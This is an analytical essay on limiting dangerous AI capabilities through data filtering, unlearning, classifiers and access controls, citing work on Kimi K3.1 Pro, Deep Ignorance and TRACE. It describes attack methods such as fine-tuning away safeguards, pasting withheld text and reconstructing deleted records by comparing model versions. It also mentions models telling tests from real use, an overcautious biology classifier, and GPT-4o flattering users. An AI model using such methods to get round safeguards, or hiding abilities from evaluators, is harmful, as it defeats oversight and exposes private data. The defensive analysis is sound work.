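Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability growing during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the mid-training data (specialised text used to train a model between pretraining and fine-tuning) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

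The company then measured the effect with its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives a program's source code, its compiled version and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run commands the model chooses. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

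The later training therefore raised the score by 47.7 points with the filter and would have raised it by 57.2 without it, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That could help the owner of one particular program, but many attackers can choose among targets and need to break into only one.

The stage at which Moonshot filtered probably explains part of this weak effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, and Maier places the filtering in the mid-training and reinforcement-learning stages. Filtering at those stages can't remove what K3 had already learned in pretraining, so Kimi K3.1 Pro received less instruction in hacking but should not be treated as a model that never learned the subject. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)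 is less specific about the stage, reporting that the company removed cyber-related data from the "training corpus", which could be taken to include the original pretraining data.

Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills than virology is. A programmer who can find and repair a memory error understands most of what an attacker needs to exploit it. Moonshot kept the general programming tasks because customers want a model that can write software, so the model could still infer much of what the filter removed.

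Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid releasing weights that would raise the highest level of hacking capability among models. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Filtering moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it, so anyone who wanted to hack with a downloadable model already had a slightly better one. This met Moonshot's aim, but the result depended as much on what other companies had released as on what Moonshot left out.

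All of these scores describe the model before anyone has tried to retrain it. The articles by AsiaOne, Constantin and Maier appeared in October, before the weights were released, so they could not cover outside attacks on the released model. The most useful test would be to fine-tune it on examples of working exploits and see how quickly the score rises from 81% to 90.5%. The smaller experiments give some reason to expect a quick recovery, because their resistance came from keeping the subject out from the start of pretraining. Retraining 2.8 trillion weights takes far more hardware than the two chips used for the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Most individuals could not do it, but a government or a well-funded criminal group probably could.

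## How withheld knowledge comes back

Retraining a model takes hardware and suitable documents, and most users of a closed model can't do it. But missing knowledge can also come back without retraining. A user can put the text in the prompt, or the model can infer a missing fact from the documents it was trained on. Someone who kept an earlier version of the model can also compare it with the new one and reconstruct text that the developer deleted.

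### Giving the model the missing page

*Deep Ignorance* includes an open-book exam that tests what happens when a user supplies the relevant text. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts from the biology documents they had used to design their filter. An expert should know the answers without the abstracts, while anyone else should find the questions hard without them and trivial with them. The models took the exam once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

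The filtered models did well when given the abstract, and so did the unfiltered one. Only circuit breaking hurt performance, because it disrupts a model's processing of any text on the subject, including text the user supplies.

A developer can combine filtering with circuit breaking so that each makes up for the other's weakness. However, none of the models, including those with both safeguards, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage. The fine-tuning presumably undid the circuit breaking, and the passage supplied the information that filtering had left out.

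The exam was easy by design, since each answer depended on one fact in one short text. The results show that a model can read about a subject it never learned, but not whether such a model could help with a long project.

### Why perfect unlearning doesn't prevent this

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that no unlearning method can stop a user from reintroducing knowledge. Their argument relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to do a new task from a description or examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

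They illustrate this with a model that knows six simple features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. It has learned that anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. The developer wants to forbid the subject of tigers and removes the concept perfectly. A user can then write that a "tiger" is a big striped cat, and the model can answer questions about tigers again. The user could also choose another name for the animal, so blocking the word "tiger" wouldn't help. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", and then the model could no longer recognise zebras.

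In symbols, let M be the original model, M′ the unlearned one and X the forbidden questions. The claim is that a user can find a prompt for which

M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X),

meaning that the unlearned model with the prompt answers about as the original did without it. A better unlearning method doesn't help, because the best possible result is a model that never saw the material, and such a model can learn about tigers from the prompt too. The argument therefore also applies to data filtering.

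Shumailov and colleagues present an argument without experimental evidence, and it is strongest when the missing idea is a short combination of things the model knows. A user can define a tiger in one sentence, but a laboratory procedure may depend on dozens of quantities and timings that nobody can deduce from general chemistry. The user would have to supply those too, and a user who can supply most of them already has most of what the model was withholding.

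They conclude that developers need to filter content while people are using the model, but they expect such filters to have limits too. If a model explains nine chemical recipes and declines the tenth, a malicious user can learn from the refusal which one to look into.

Making a model unable to use supplied text has its own drawback. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) examines how unlearning affects a model's ability to use forgotten knowledge when a user provides it. Suppose a company removes a customer's details from its model and later gives the model that customer's file to answer a complaint. The company would want the model to read the file normally. The developer of the biology model wants it to remain unable to use papers on weaponising pathogens, even when a user supplies them, so the right behaviour depends on why the developer removed the material.

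### Does the model help someone who already has the passage?

*Deep Ignorance* responds that if a model can find a dangerous passage with a search tool, a person can use the same tool without the model. The model then provides little uplift, meaning help beyond what someone could have managed alone.

The reply is convincing for the open-book exam, because Claude wrote the questions so that anyone with the abstract could answer them. It is much weaker when the hard part is finding and combining many passages. For example, someone restoring an old aircraft engine might need 20 settings scattered through 2,000 manuals. At 20 minutes per manual, reading them all would take 667 hours, or about 17 working weeks. A model could search them far faster, so it would do most of the work of finding the settings even though the restorer already had access to every manual.

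A filtered model might be worse than an unfiltered one at finding the missing knowledge online. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their field online. They think the same may be true of models, but know of no direct test in large models. They want to see a comparison of two models with search tools, one that knows the subject and one that doesn't, on complex real-world tasks.

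Such a test could give a very different result from the open-book exam. Suppose some of the manuals contradict each other, and a model that knows about engines picks the right value 99% of the time, while one that doesn't picks it 90% of the time. If the engine needs all 20 settings to be right, the first model succeeds 82% of the time (0.99^20) and the second only 12% (0.90^20). The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody notices them, but it shows how filtering could hinder a long project even if it makes little difference to single questions.

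The ignorant model could narrow the gap by reading an introductory textbook first. Research on ordinary facts also suggests that searching can make up for some missing knowledge. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes models that learn to search during pretraining. They do better on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge than models trained with the same amount of computation. The paper's hypothesis is that this helps small models most, because the search results compensate for how little these models store. If developers adopt this kind of training widely, leaving facts out of the weights will provide less protection.

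The provider of a closed model can control some of the material that enters its context. *Deep Ignorance* suggests putting dual-use knowledge in a separate database that the model can access only when serving a trusted user. A vaccine researcher would then get useful answers from the same filtered model that lacks the knowledge to answer a stranger. The database's permission check is an enforced barrier, and it is worth having because filtering keeps the same material out of the weights. But the check doesn't stop a stranger from pasting in a paper found elsewhere, so the approach works best for material that is hard to find.

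The developer of an open-weight model can't do the same, because users can connect the model to any search tool. Casper and colleagues list a tamper-resistant defence against this as an unsolved problem.

### Inferring a fact that no document contains

A model can sometimes infer a missing fact without anyone supplying it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could infer censored knowledge by combining hints from many training documents. They called this inductive out-of-context reasoning, "out of context" because the hints are in the training data and not in the prompt.

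In one experiment, researchers gave five famous cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, but none identified a coded city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the coded city so that the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour, and the researchers slightly altered the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match figures the model had memorised.

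One such distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third usually identifies the right one. A person could find the city with a globe and some string, but the model had to do it during training, while learning only to predict distances.

When the researchers asked which city the code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average across the five cities. It could also use the answer without writing out any reasoning. In multiple-choice questions about typical food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

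A filter that judges documents one at a time would have let all of these statements through, because each is harmless and none names the city. In another experiment, the evidence was spread across many individual coin flips. Models had to infer from them whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence. Their direct answers were often wrong, but researchers could tell which coin a model had seen from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. This worked for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

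GPT-3.5 did much worse with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than after training on them. Treutlein and colleagues took this as evidence that the inference happened during training. A developer would have trouble catching the inference at that stage, because nobody writes the conclusion down.

Recovering a missing laboratory method would be harder than this experiment. The training data covered a single narrow task, with thousands of clues and nothing irrelevant. The model's earlier training had also covered Paris and its location, so the model only had to link the city to a code name. If that training had never mentioned Paris, the distances would have led to an unnamed spot in northern France. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks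 they compared, and current models are far more capable than either.

Whether a model can infer a missing fact also depends on whether the remaining documents determine it. A model can work out a city's location from its distances to three other cities whose locations it knows, but it can't work out an arbitrary password from documents that don't contain it. Much of experimental biology falls between these cases. General principles can narrow down which changes to a virus might have a particular effect, but researchers run experiments because the principles often don't settle the answer. Filtered results should therefore be hardest to infer when people could discover them only by measurement.

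Later experiments found that models also infer habits from their training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several. In one, researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to act in other ways as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Someone checking that training data for harmful content would have found only old bird names.

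### Can harmless data produce dangerous abilities?

As of 2026, researchers don't know how serious this problem is for real filters. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter has approved. They also ask how much data this would take, how good it would have to be, and how the answer changes as models grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes the relationship between training data and the abilities that emerge from it as not yet fully understood.

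The evidence from existing filters is mixed. The filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* apparently hadn't inferred the missing facts from the rest of their training data, since they could only guess when they weren't shown the answer options. But those models were small, and larger models should be better at inference.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model, is a more worrying case because it became much better at hacking during further training, even though Moonshot had removed the security material from the data. This shows that removing the obvious documents may not stop an ability from growing. It isn't a clean example of harmless data alone producing a dangerous ability, because the model it was built on could already hack to some extent and the filter may have missed some material.

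A developer can't tell whether a model has a dangerous ability by inspecting the filter, because even a perfect filter would let through harmless clues that a model could combine. The practical response is to test the finished model for that ability, and to repeat the test on each larger model even if the filter hasn't changed.

### How deleting a text can expose it

Suppose a hospital releases a model trained on patient records, and a patient then asks for their record to be deleted. The safest form of unlearning is to retrain the model without that record, which leaves nothing for an attack on the new model alone to recover. But someone who kept the old model can now compare two versions that differ mainly because of that record.

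Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, turned this difference into an attack. Their method chooses each next word of the deleted text by combining the predictions of both versions:

log q = log p_new + w × (log p_old − log p_new).

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the old and new versions of the model give a word, and q is the attacker's estimate of how likely the word is in the deleted text. When w is 1, the formula gives the old model's prediction. A larger w exaggerates whatever changed between the versions. The researchers set w to 2 for a small model called Phi-1.5 and to 1.4 for Llama 2 7B.

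With w at 2, the formula amounts to squaring the old probability and dividing by the new one. Suppose the attacker has the words "The patient was prescribed" and wants to know what comes next:

| Next word | Old model | New model | Score (old² ÷ new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| insulin | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

The old model on its own would output "aspirin", which is common in medical text generally. The comparison gives "insulin", because removing the record made that word much less likely.

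Rare words can cause false alarms. If a nonsense word had a probability of one in ten million in the old model and one in a million billion in the new one, its score would be 10, which is higher than the score for "insulin". The method therefore considers only words that are at least a hundred-thousandth as probable as the old model's most probable word, which excludes the nonsense word.

Besides the two models, the attacker needs the start of each passage, which in most of the tests meant the first half of a sentence. For a medical record, this could be a name, a date of birth and the date of a visit. An attacker who can't get the weights could use output probabilities instead, but only if they saved the old model's probabilities before the deletion.

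In the tests on news articles, Wu and colleagues recovered the rest of the passage word for word in 22.4% of cases by comparing the two versions of Phi-1.5. They recovered it in 10.1% of cases using the old model alone and in 0.4% using the new one alone. On 1,000 invented medical records, the figures were 21% for the comparison, 14% for the old model and zero for the new one.

For the larger Llama model, the comparison raised exact recovery on the news articles only from 38.4% to 43.8%. Most of the leak came from the old model, and later deletion can't undo that. The comparison also helped less when the old model had memorised the text more thoroughly, because there was less left to recover. Publishing a corrected model therefore doesn't protect a patient whose record was in an earlier release, and it can make the record somewhat easier to recover.

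In these tests, the researchers started both versions from the same pretrained model and repeated only the fine-tuning. If a developer repeated the pretraining too, chance differences between the two runs would probably make the comparison less precise.

### Reconstructing a text without knowing how it starts

Because retraining is expensive, most developers instead use approximate unlearning methods such as gradient ascent. *TRACE* (2026) shows that these methods can expose the deleted text to an attacker who knows nothing about it beforehand.

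The attack begins by identifying the words in the deleted text. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. In most of the models tested, unlearning changed these lists only for tokens that appeared in the unlearning data. Comparing the model's lists before and after unlearning therefore gives a short vocabulary for the deleted text, which makes the search far smaller.

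The attack then builds sentences from that vocabulary one token at a time. It keeps the candidates that the old model found natural and the new model finds strange. To measure this, it uses perplexity, a number that is low when a model finds a text predictable. In simplified form, the score is

(new perplexity − old perplexity) ÷ (old perplexity)².

Some invented figures show how it works:

| Candidate | Old perplexity | New perplexity | Score |
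|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted sentence | 5 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary sentence | 5 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Jumbled words | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.002 |

The jumbled words changed most in absolute terms, but the division penalises them because they never made sense. The real method increases this penalty as a sentence gets longer, because the start of a real sentence can also look odd. It also collects many different openings before completing any of them, so it doesn't keep finding the same sentence.

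In tests on facts about invented authors and on news sentences, models unlearned eight texts at a time. *TRACE* recovered 61% to 96% of the texts exactly, depending on the model and unlearning method. With 128 texts in a batch, it still recovered 71% to 74% on Llama 2 7B.

The attack is weaker without access to the model's weights. In one set of tests on a small model, using only output probabilities lowered exact recovery from 76% to 55%. Exact retraining helped much more. In one comparison, the attack recovered 51% of the texts after approximate unlearning but only 5% after retraining. Approximate unlearning makes the deleted text identifiable by pushing down its probability, while retraining only removes whatever the text had added.

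The two attacks need different things and recover different amounts:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Type of unlearning | Texts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Weights or output probabilities of both versions, and the start of each text | Exact | 22% and 44% on news, for two models |
| *TRACE* | Weights of both versions | Approximate | 61% to 96% |
| *TRACE* | Output probabilities of both versions | Approximate | 28% to 58% |
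| *TRACE* | Both versions | Exact | 5% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different models and amounts of training. The percentages probably also overstate the danger for text that appeared once among billions of other passages in a model's training data. Models in the *TRACE* experiments usually trained on the texts five times during fine-tuning shortly before the deletion, and recovery improved with more passes.

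### Who has both versions?

Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model before the deletion can download the new version and compare the two. For a closed model, insiders are the most likely to make this comparison. Companies keep old versions so they can undo a bad update or show an auditor what changed, and *TRACE* points out that engineers and auditors may have legitimate access to both versions. Customers could also do so if a provider offers both versions at once and reveals output probabilities.

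None of the defences tested so far is satisfactory. Wu and colleagues found that adding noise during retraining could remove most of the advantage an attacker gains from the comparison, but the model then lost nearly everything it had learned from the data it was supposed to keep. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as the deleted material only slightly reduced recovery. In the *TRACE* tests, storing the new model's weights in compressed form left exact recovery at 95%. Further fine-tuning helped somewhat because it changed more tokens, which makes the search longer.

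Deletion can also reduce other people's privacy. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which comparing the model before and after deletion made it easier to tell whether a given text was in the training data, even for texts that nobody had asked to delete.

These attacks matter less for dangerous biology, because someone who has the old biology model can ask it questions or fine-tune away its refusals, and has little need to reconstruct the exact documents. Comparing the old model with the new one could still show which topics the developer considered dangerous enough to remove. These attacks matter most for specific texts whose exact wording needs protecting, such as a medical record or a confidential report.

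If a developer filters the data before training the first version, there is no earlier model to compare it with. But if the developer also trains an unfiltered version for trusted users, anyone with access to both could try to compare them. The developer should therefore control access to old and unfiltered versions as strictly as access to the deleted text, and delete versions nobody needs.

### The condition that each route breaks

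Pasting a passage that contains the withheld knowledge into the prompt breaks the condition that nobody can supply it again. If the developer connects the model to a search tool, the knowledge may no longer be absent either, because the system then includes whatever the tool can find. Better filtering or unlearning can't fix either failure, because both happen outside the model's weights.

Out-of-context reasoning breaks the condition that nobody can work out the withheld knowledge from what remains. This condition is the hardest to check in advance, because a developer can list who has access to a model or database but not every conclusion a model might draw from billions of documents.

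When an attacker who has the old weights compares the two versions, the condition of absence fails, because the old weights still contain the deleted text to some extent, however well the new model has forgotten it. An attacker who saved only the old model's output probabilities has no copy of the model that contains the text, but works it out from those probabilities and the new model. In this case, the condition about inference fails.

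## Which safeguard holds against whom

A chat user, a thief with a copy of the weights and a misled agent have different ways around a safeguard. The table rates each of six measures, used on its own, against the five kinds of party. As before, a "guarantee" means the party can't reach the harmful result. "Good" means getting past the measure usually takes real effort, and "weak" means modest effort is enough.

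| Party | Hidden prompt | Hidden tool | Unlearning | Data filtering | Permission check | Screening classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Good | Good | Good | Good | Guarantee | Good |
| Determined user | Weak | Weak | Weak to good | Good, unless the user supplies the text | Guarantee | Good |
| Customer who can fine-tune | Weak | Weak | Weak | Good, unless the customer has the right data | Guarantee | Good |
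| Holder of the weights | None | None | Weak | Depends on the attacker's data | Guarantee for the host's systems, none for knowledge | None |
| The model as an agent | None | Weak | Good, unless it can look things up | Good, unless it can look things up | Guarantee | Good |

The ratings for a hidden tool apply to a server that would still run the tool for anyone who called it by name. A permission check guarantees only what its rule covers, and only if every attempt passes through it.

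Almost any safeguard works against ordinary users, so months of trouble-free use are poor evidence that a particular one is strong. A prompt containing a working password looks as safe as a locked server until a determined user tries to extract the password.

A classifier works better than unlearning against a customer who can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge, but the provider's classifier still checks every answer. The customer could try to train the model to answer in a code that the classifier doesn't detect, so the provider should check the training examples too.

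### What survives when the weights are public

Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out every safeguard the host used to run, including logs and account limits. Casper and colleagues still think publishing filters alongside open weights is valuable, but they call the filters trivial to disable. Only barriers on other people's computers, such as a shop's payment server, still work.

Filtering remains partly effective because an attacker has to teach the model what it never learned, though this can take little effort.

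In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out viral proteins. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins. Recovering the lost capability cost roughly $15 for a 650-million-weight model and between $47 and $79 for a 3-billion-weight one. If the cost keeps rising with size, it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. These models are also a hard case for filtering because public databases hold most of the missing sequences, whereas good documents on weaponising a pathogen are harder to find.

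However, only one attacker has to do the work of restoring a filtered model, because that attacker can then share it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Testing an omission and inspecting a check

A developer's only evidence that a model lacks some knowledge is a set of failed attacks, and a different attack might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues list several ways to alter a model that research on tamper resistance has mostly ignored, such as deleting some weights, merging two models, or storing the weights less precisely. They knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a hostile fine-tuning test before release.

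The model's own behaviour can also distort a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Fine-tuning attacks are probably less affected, because they train the model to score well.

An engineer can learn how the shop's refund limit treats every possible amount by reading the line of code that rejects anything above $500, without having to attack it. The engineer must also confirm that this is the program running and that no other program can pay out money. Missing tools and credentials are almost as easy to inspect, but a classifier is harder, even though it also runs outside the model.

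Inspection shows what a rule does, but the rule may still be the wrong one, and testers may find a harmful series of calls that it allows. A developer can therefore both inspect and test a permission check, but can only test for knowledge that is supposed to be gone.

### Limits as a goal separate from alignment

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control, which means limiting what a model can do, as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make models follow people's intentions and values. Most developers now pursue such limits as part of alignment. But aligned behaviour depends on context. An answer that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits that apply in every context. Siddiqui and colleagues also worry that developers who think only of alignment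 will concentrate on training the model and neglect its data and the software around it.

They divide the possible controls into three layers:

- **Data.** Filtering can keep an ability from forming, but the developer has to find nearly every document that teaches it. If some are missed, the remedy is another expensive training run.
- **Learning.** Unlearning and refusal training can work from an incomplete set of examples, but further training can reverse them.
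- **System.** Permission checks can give guarantees, and classifiers can catch harmful answers that a model pieces together from harmless facts. Neither restrains someone who runs the model alone.

Because these weaknesses differ, Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to combine all three layers, with the most weight on data for open-weight models.

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model needs such limits as a backstop, because false context can lead it to do harm it would otherwise decline to do. This argument is convincing for any model that people can still trick. They also conjecture that the limits, rather than alignment, cause most of the performance loss from safety training, and they cite refusals of harmless requests as a sign of this. If so, moving some limits out of the model might make it more useful. The conjecture is hard to test because developers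 usually train for both goals at once.

Siddiqui and colleagues' idea of an absolute limit fits only a few subjects, such as making human pathogens deadlier. For most dual-use virology, the right answer depends on who is asking. They acknowledge the conflict between safety and usefulness, but a limit that ignores context can't resolve it.

### When two layers fail together

Adding a layer helps only if it stops attempts that the others miss. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, the chance is still one in ten. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods and tentatively concluded that many share causes of failure. They think research should often favour a method that fails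 differently from the rest, even over a more reliable one.

Most pairs of safeguards fall between these extremes. For two layers A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Suppose two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get through both. If B misses 60% of the attacks that A misses, 6% get through both. Testing each layer separately would give the same 10% miss rate in both cases, so developers should test B on the attacks that A misses.

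Several common combinations share a weakness:

- Fine-tuning can undo refusal training and unlearning at the same time.
- A data filter and a classifier built from the same list of dangerous topics will both overlook a topic that nobody put on it.
- Uppala's proxy used the same tags to hide tools and to check calls, so one wrong tag would defeat both.
- A leak of the weights gets around everything that the host runs.

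Filtering and a hosted classifier make a better pair. Clever wording may get past the classifier, but it can't bring out knowledge that the model never learned. A user can paste in the missing text, but then the classifier can read it too.

Even well-matched layers can fail together if an attacker defeats each in turn, as happened to filtering and circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*. Calculations like the one above treat failures as chance events, but a capable attacker deliberately makes them happen together.

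### Access for verified users

A classifier can't always judge a request from its text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates this with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system.

Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers by subject and risk and asking for proof of identity or qualifications before releasing the sensitive ones. Basic biology would be open to everyone. Gene-editing protocols might require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. This would also make it harder to get a dangerous answer by splitting the question into innocent-looking pieces, because the sensitive pieces would still need authorisation.

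Leading developers now offer access of this kind. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserves GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, for organisations that do legitimate research to improve health and have strong security controls.

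The difference between Fable and Mythos is an enforced barrier. Nothing is missing from Fable's weights, so a thief who copied them would have Mythos too.

### Omission combined with permission

A developer could instead serve a different filtered model to each group of users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call this the gold standard, but it requires a separate training run for every combination of subjects. Their cheaper method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to the layers of a single network. Virology text always trains the virology module, and trains the shared part of the network only some of the time. When the model runs, the modified part of each layer computes

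h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in).

Here h_in is the input, E₁ is the shared core, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if off, and the provider can set it according to the user's permissions. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one training run. The researchers compared five of them. Training those five as separate filtered models would have taken five times as much training compute.

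Roland and colleagues tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM removed the subjects better than filtering did, for much the same reason as gradient masking.

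A deterministic program outside the model looks up the user's permissions, so a jailbreak can't switch on a module that has been left out. But a thief who copies the complete model gets every module. The tests were also limited to models of at most 5 billion weights, and the retraining attack used about half a million tokens, a tiny fraction of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers don't know whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

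The restricted database suggested in *Deep Ignorance* works similarly but uses documents instead of modules. This lets the developer add or withdraw a document without any retraining.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling new data before any developer can train on it. They sort biological data into five levels. The lowest level has no restrictions and covers the vast majority of data. The highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. For especially sensitive data, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer, and only checked results would leave it.

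Such controls would keep filtering effective for longer, because an attacker needs the missing data to retrain a model. Protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues support this: their models relied on data from a particular virus family to predict its proteins well, and didn't readily learn to do so from other families' data. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for retraining would make publishing models less worrying. But controls on new data can't withdraw data that is already public.

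### What controlled access costs

Wybitul estimates that ID checks cost less than $2 per user, and that requiring one for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The burden would fall unevenly, though, because a virologist would need clearance for nearly every query.

Something similar happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that they diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and cut these diversions by about 85%, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology.

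A developer can correct an overcautious classifier within weeks. Correcting an overcautious data filter takes more training, and Casper and colleagues warn that faults in the data may not become apparent until the end of a long training run. Publishing weights is even harder to reverse. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it could not recall gpt-oss in the same way because that model's weights are public.

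Identity checks link people's names to their questions, which creates risks of surveillance and leaks. They also exclude legitimate researchers whose countries don't issue the required certificates. heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that OpenAI initially limited access to qualified business customers in the United States. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who can't get the usual documents, but this takes staff time and makes inconsistent decisions more likely.

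A qualification also doesn't show what someone intends to do. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases Anthropic disclosed in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* (Kanchwala) reports that the scientists had links to states. Scientists like these might well have a biosafety certificate or an institution to vouch for them.

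Wybitul argues that verifying users can be a clear improvement wherever the system would otherwise refuse. That is true only if the check keeps out nearly everyone dangerous. Verified users should therefore get access only to the subjects their work requires, and the provider should keep monitoring how they use that access.

### Safeguards for the refund agent

The shop should keep every refund credential away from the agent and have the payment server reject refund requests from the agent's login. It should restrict gift cards, discount codes and credit notes in the same way. Hiding the refund tool is worthwhile for convenience. The shop should use the system prompt to tell the agent that staff handle refunds, and should put nothing secret in it. It should not use filtering or unlearning, because the agent has to talk about refunds.

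False promises need a different safeguard. When a customer asks about a refund, a program can insert a standard message with the status from the payment records, so that the model doesn't write that part of the reply. A classifier can catch other messages that seem to promise money and hold them until an employee has read them. The classifier will miss some, so the shop should decide in advance what to do about a customer who received a promise in writing.

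These choices stay the same if the shop switches to an open-weight model or someone steals the weights, because nothing that protects the money depends on keeping the model secret.

### Safeguards for the biology model

For a hosted model, the developer should start by filtering material useful mainly for weapons out of the training data. Dual-use virology can go into a restricted database, or into a separate module if GRAM proves reliable at full size, and only verified researchers should have access to it. A classifier should screen everyone else's questions and the model's answers. Verified researchers need a more permissive classifier that still blocks the few things nobody should get. Refusal training can handle plain requests, and unlearning can serve as a stopgap for material the filter missed, until the next training run.

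If the provider sells fine-tuning, it should repeat its tests on each fine-tuned model and keep the classifier running. It also has to guard the weights closely, above all those of any version that includes the dual-use material, because filtering is the only safeguard that would still work if the weights were stolen.

An open release needs a different version of the model. The developer should delete any dual-use modules from the published file, since anyone could turn on a module that was only switched off. Merging circuit breaking into the weights would make it harder for casual users to get help with dangerous papers they paste in.

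Testers should then attack this version as an outsider would, by fine-tuning it on the best documents they can find, connecting it to a search engine, and trying both together. The developer should decide whether to publish based on how the model performs after these attacks, because the modified model is closer to what the public will have. If it gives substantially more help with weapons than people can already get elsewhere, the developer should keep it hosted. If the results are acceptable, the developer can still start with a small group of users, as Casper and colleagues suggest, and look for problems before making the weights public.

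A developer whose only model learned from unfiltered data has no comparable option. If they added unlearning just before release, most of the protection would depend on a measure that people with the weights can often undo easily. Anyone who might want to publish a biology model therefore has to decide before pretraining what data to filter out.
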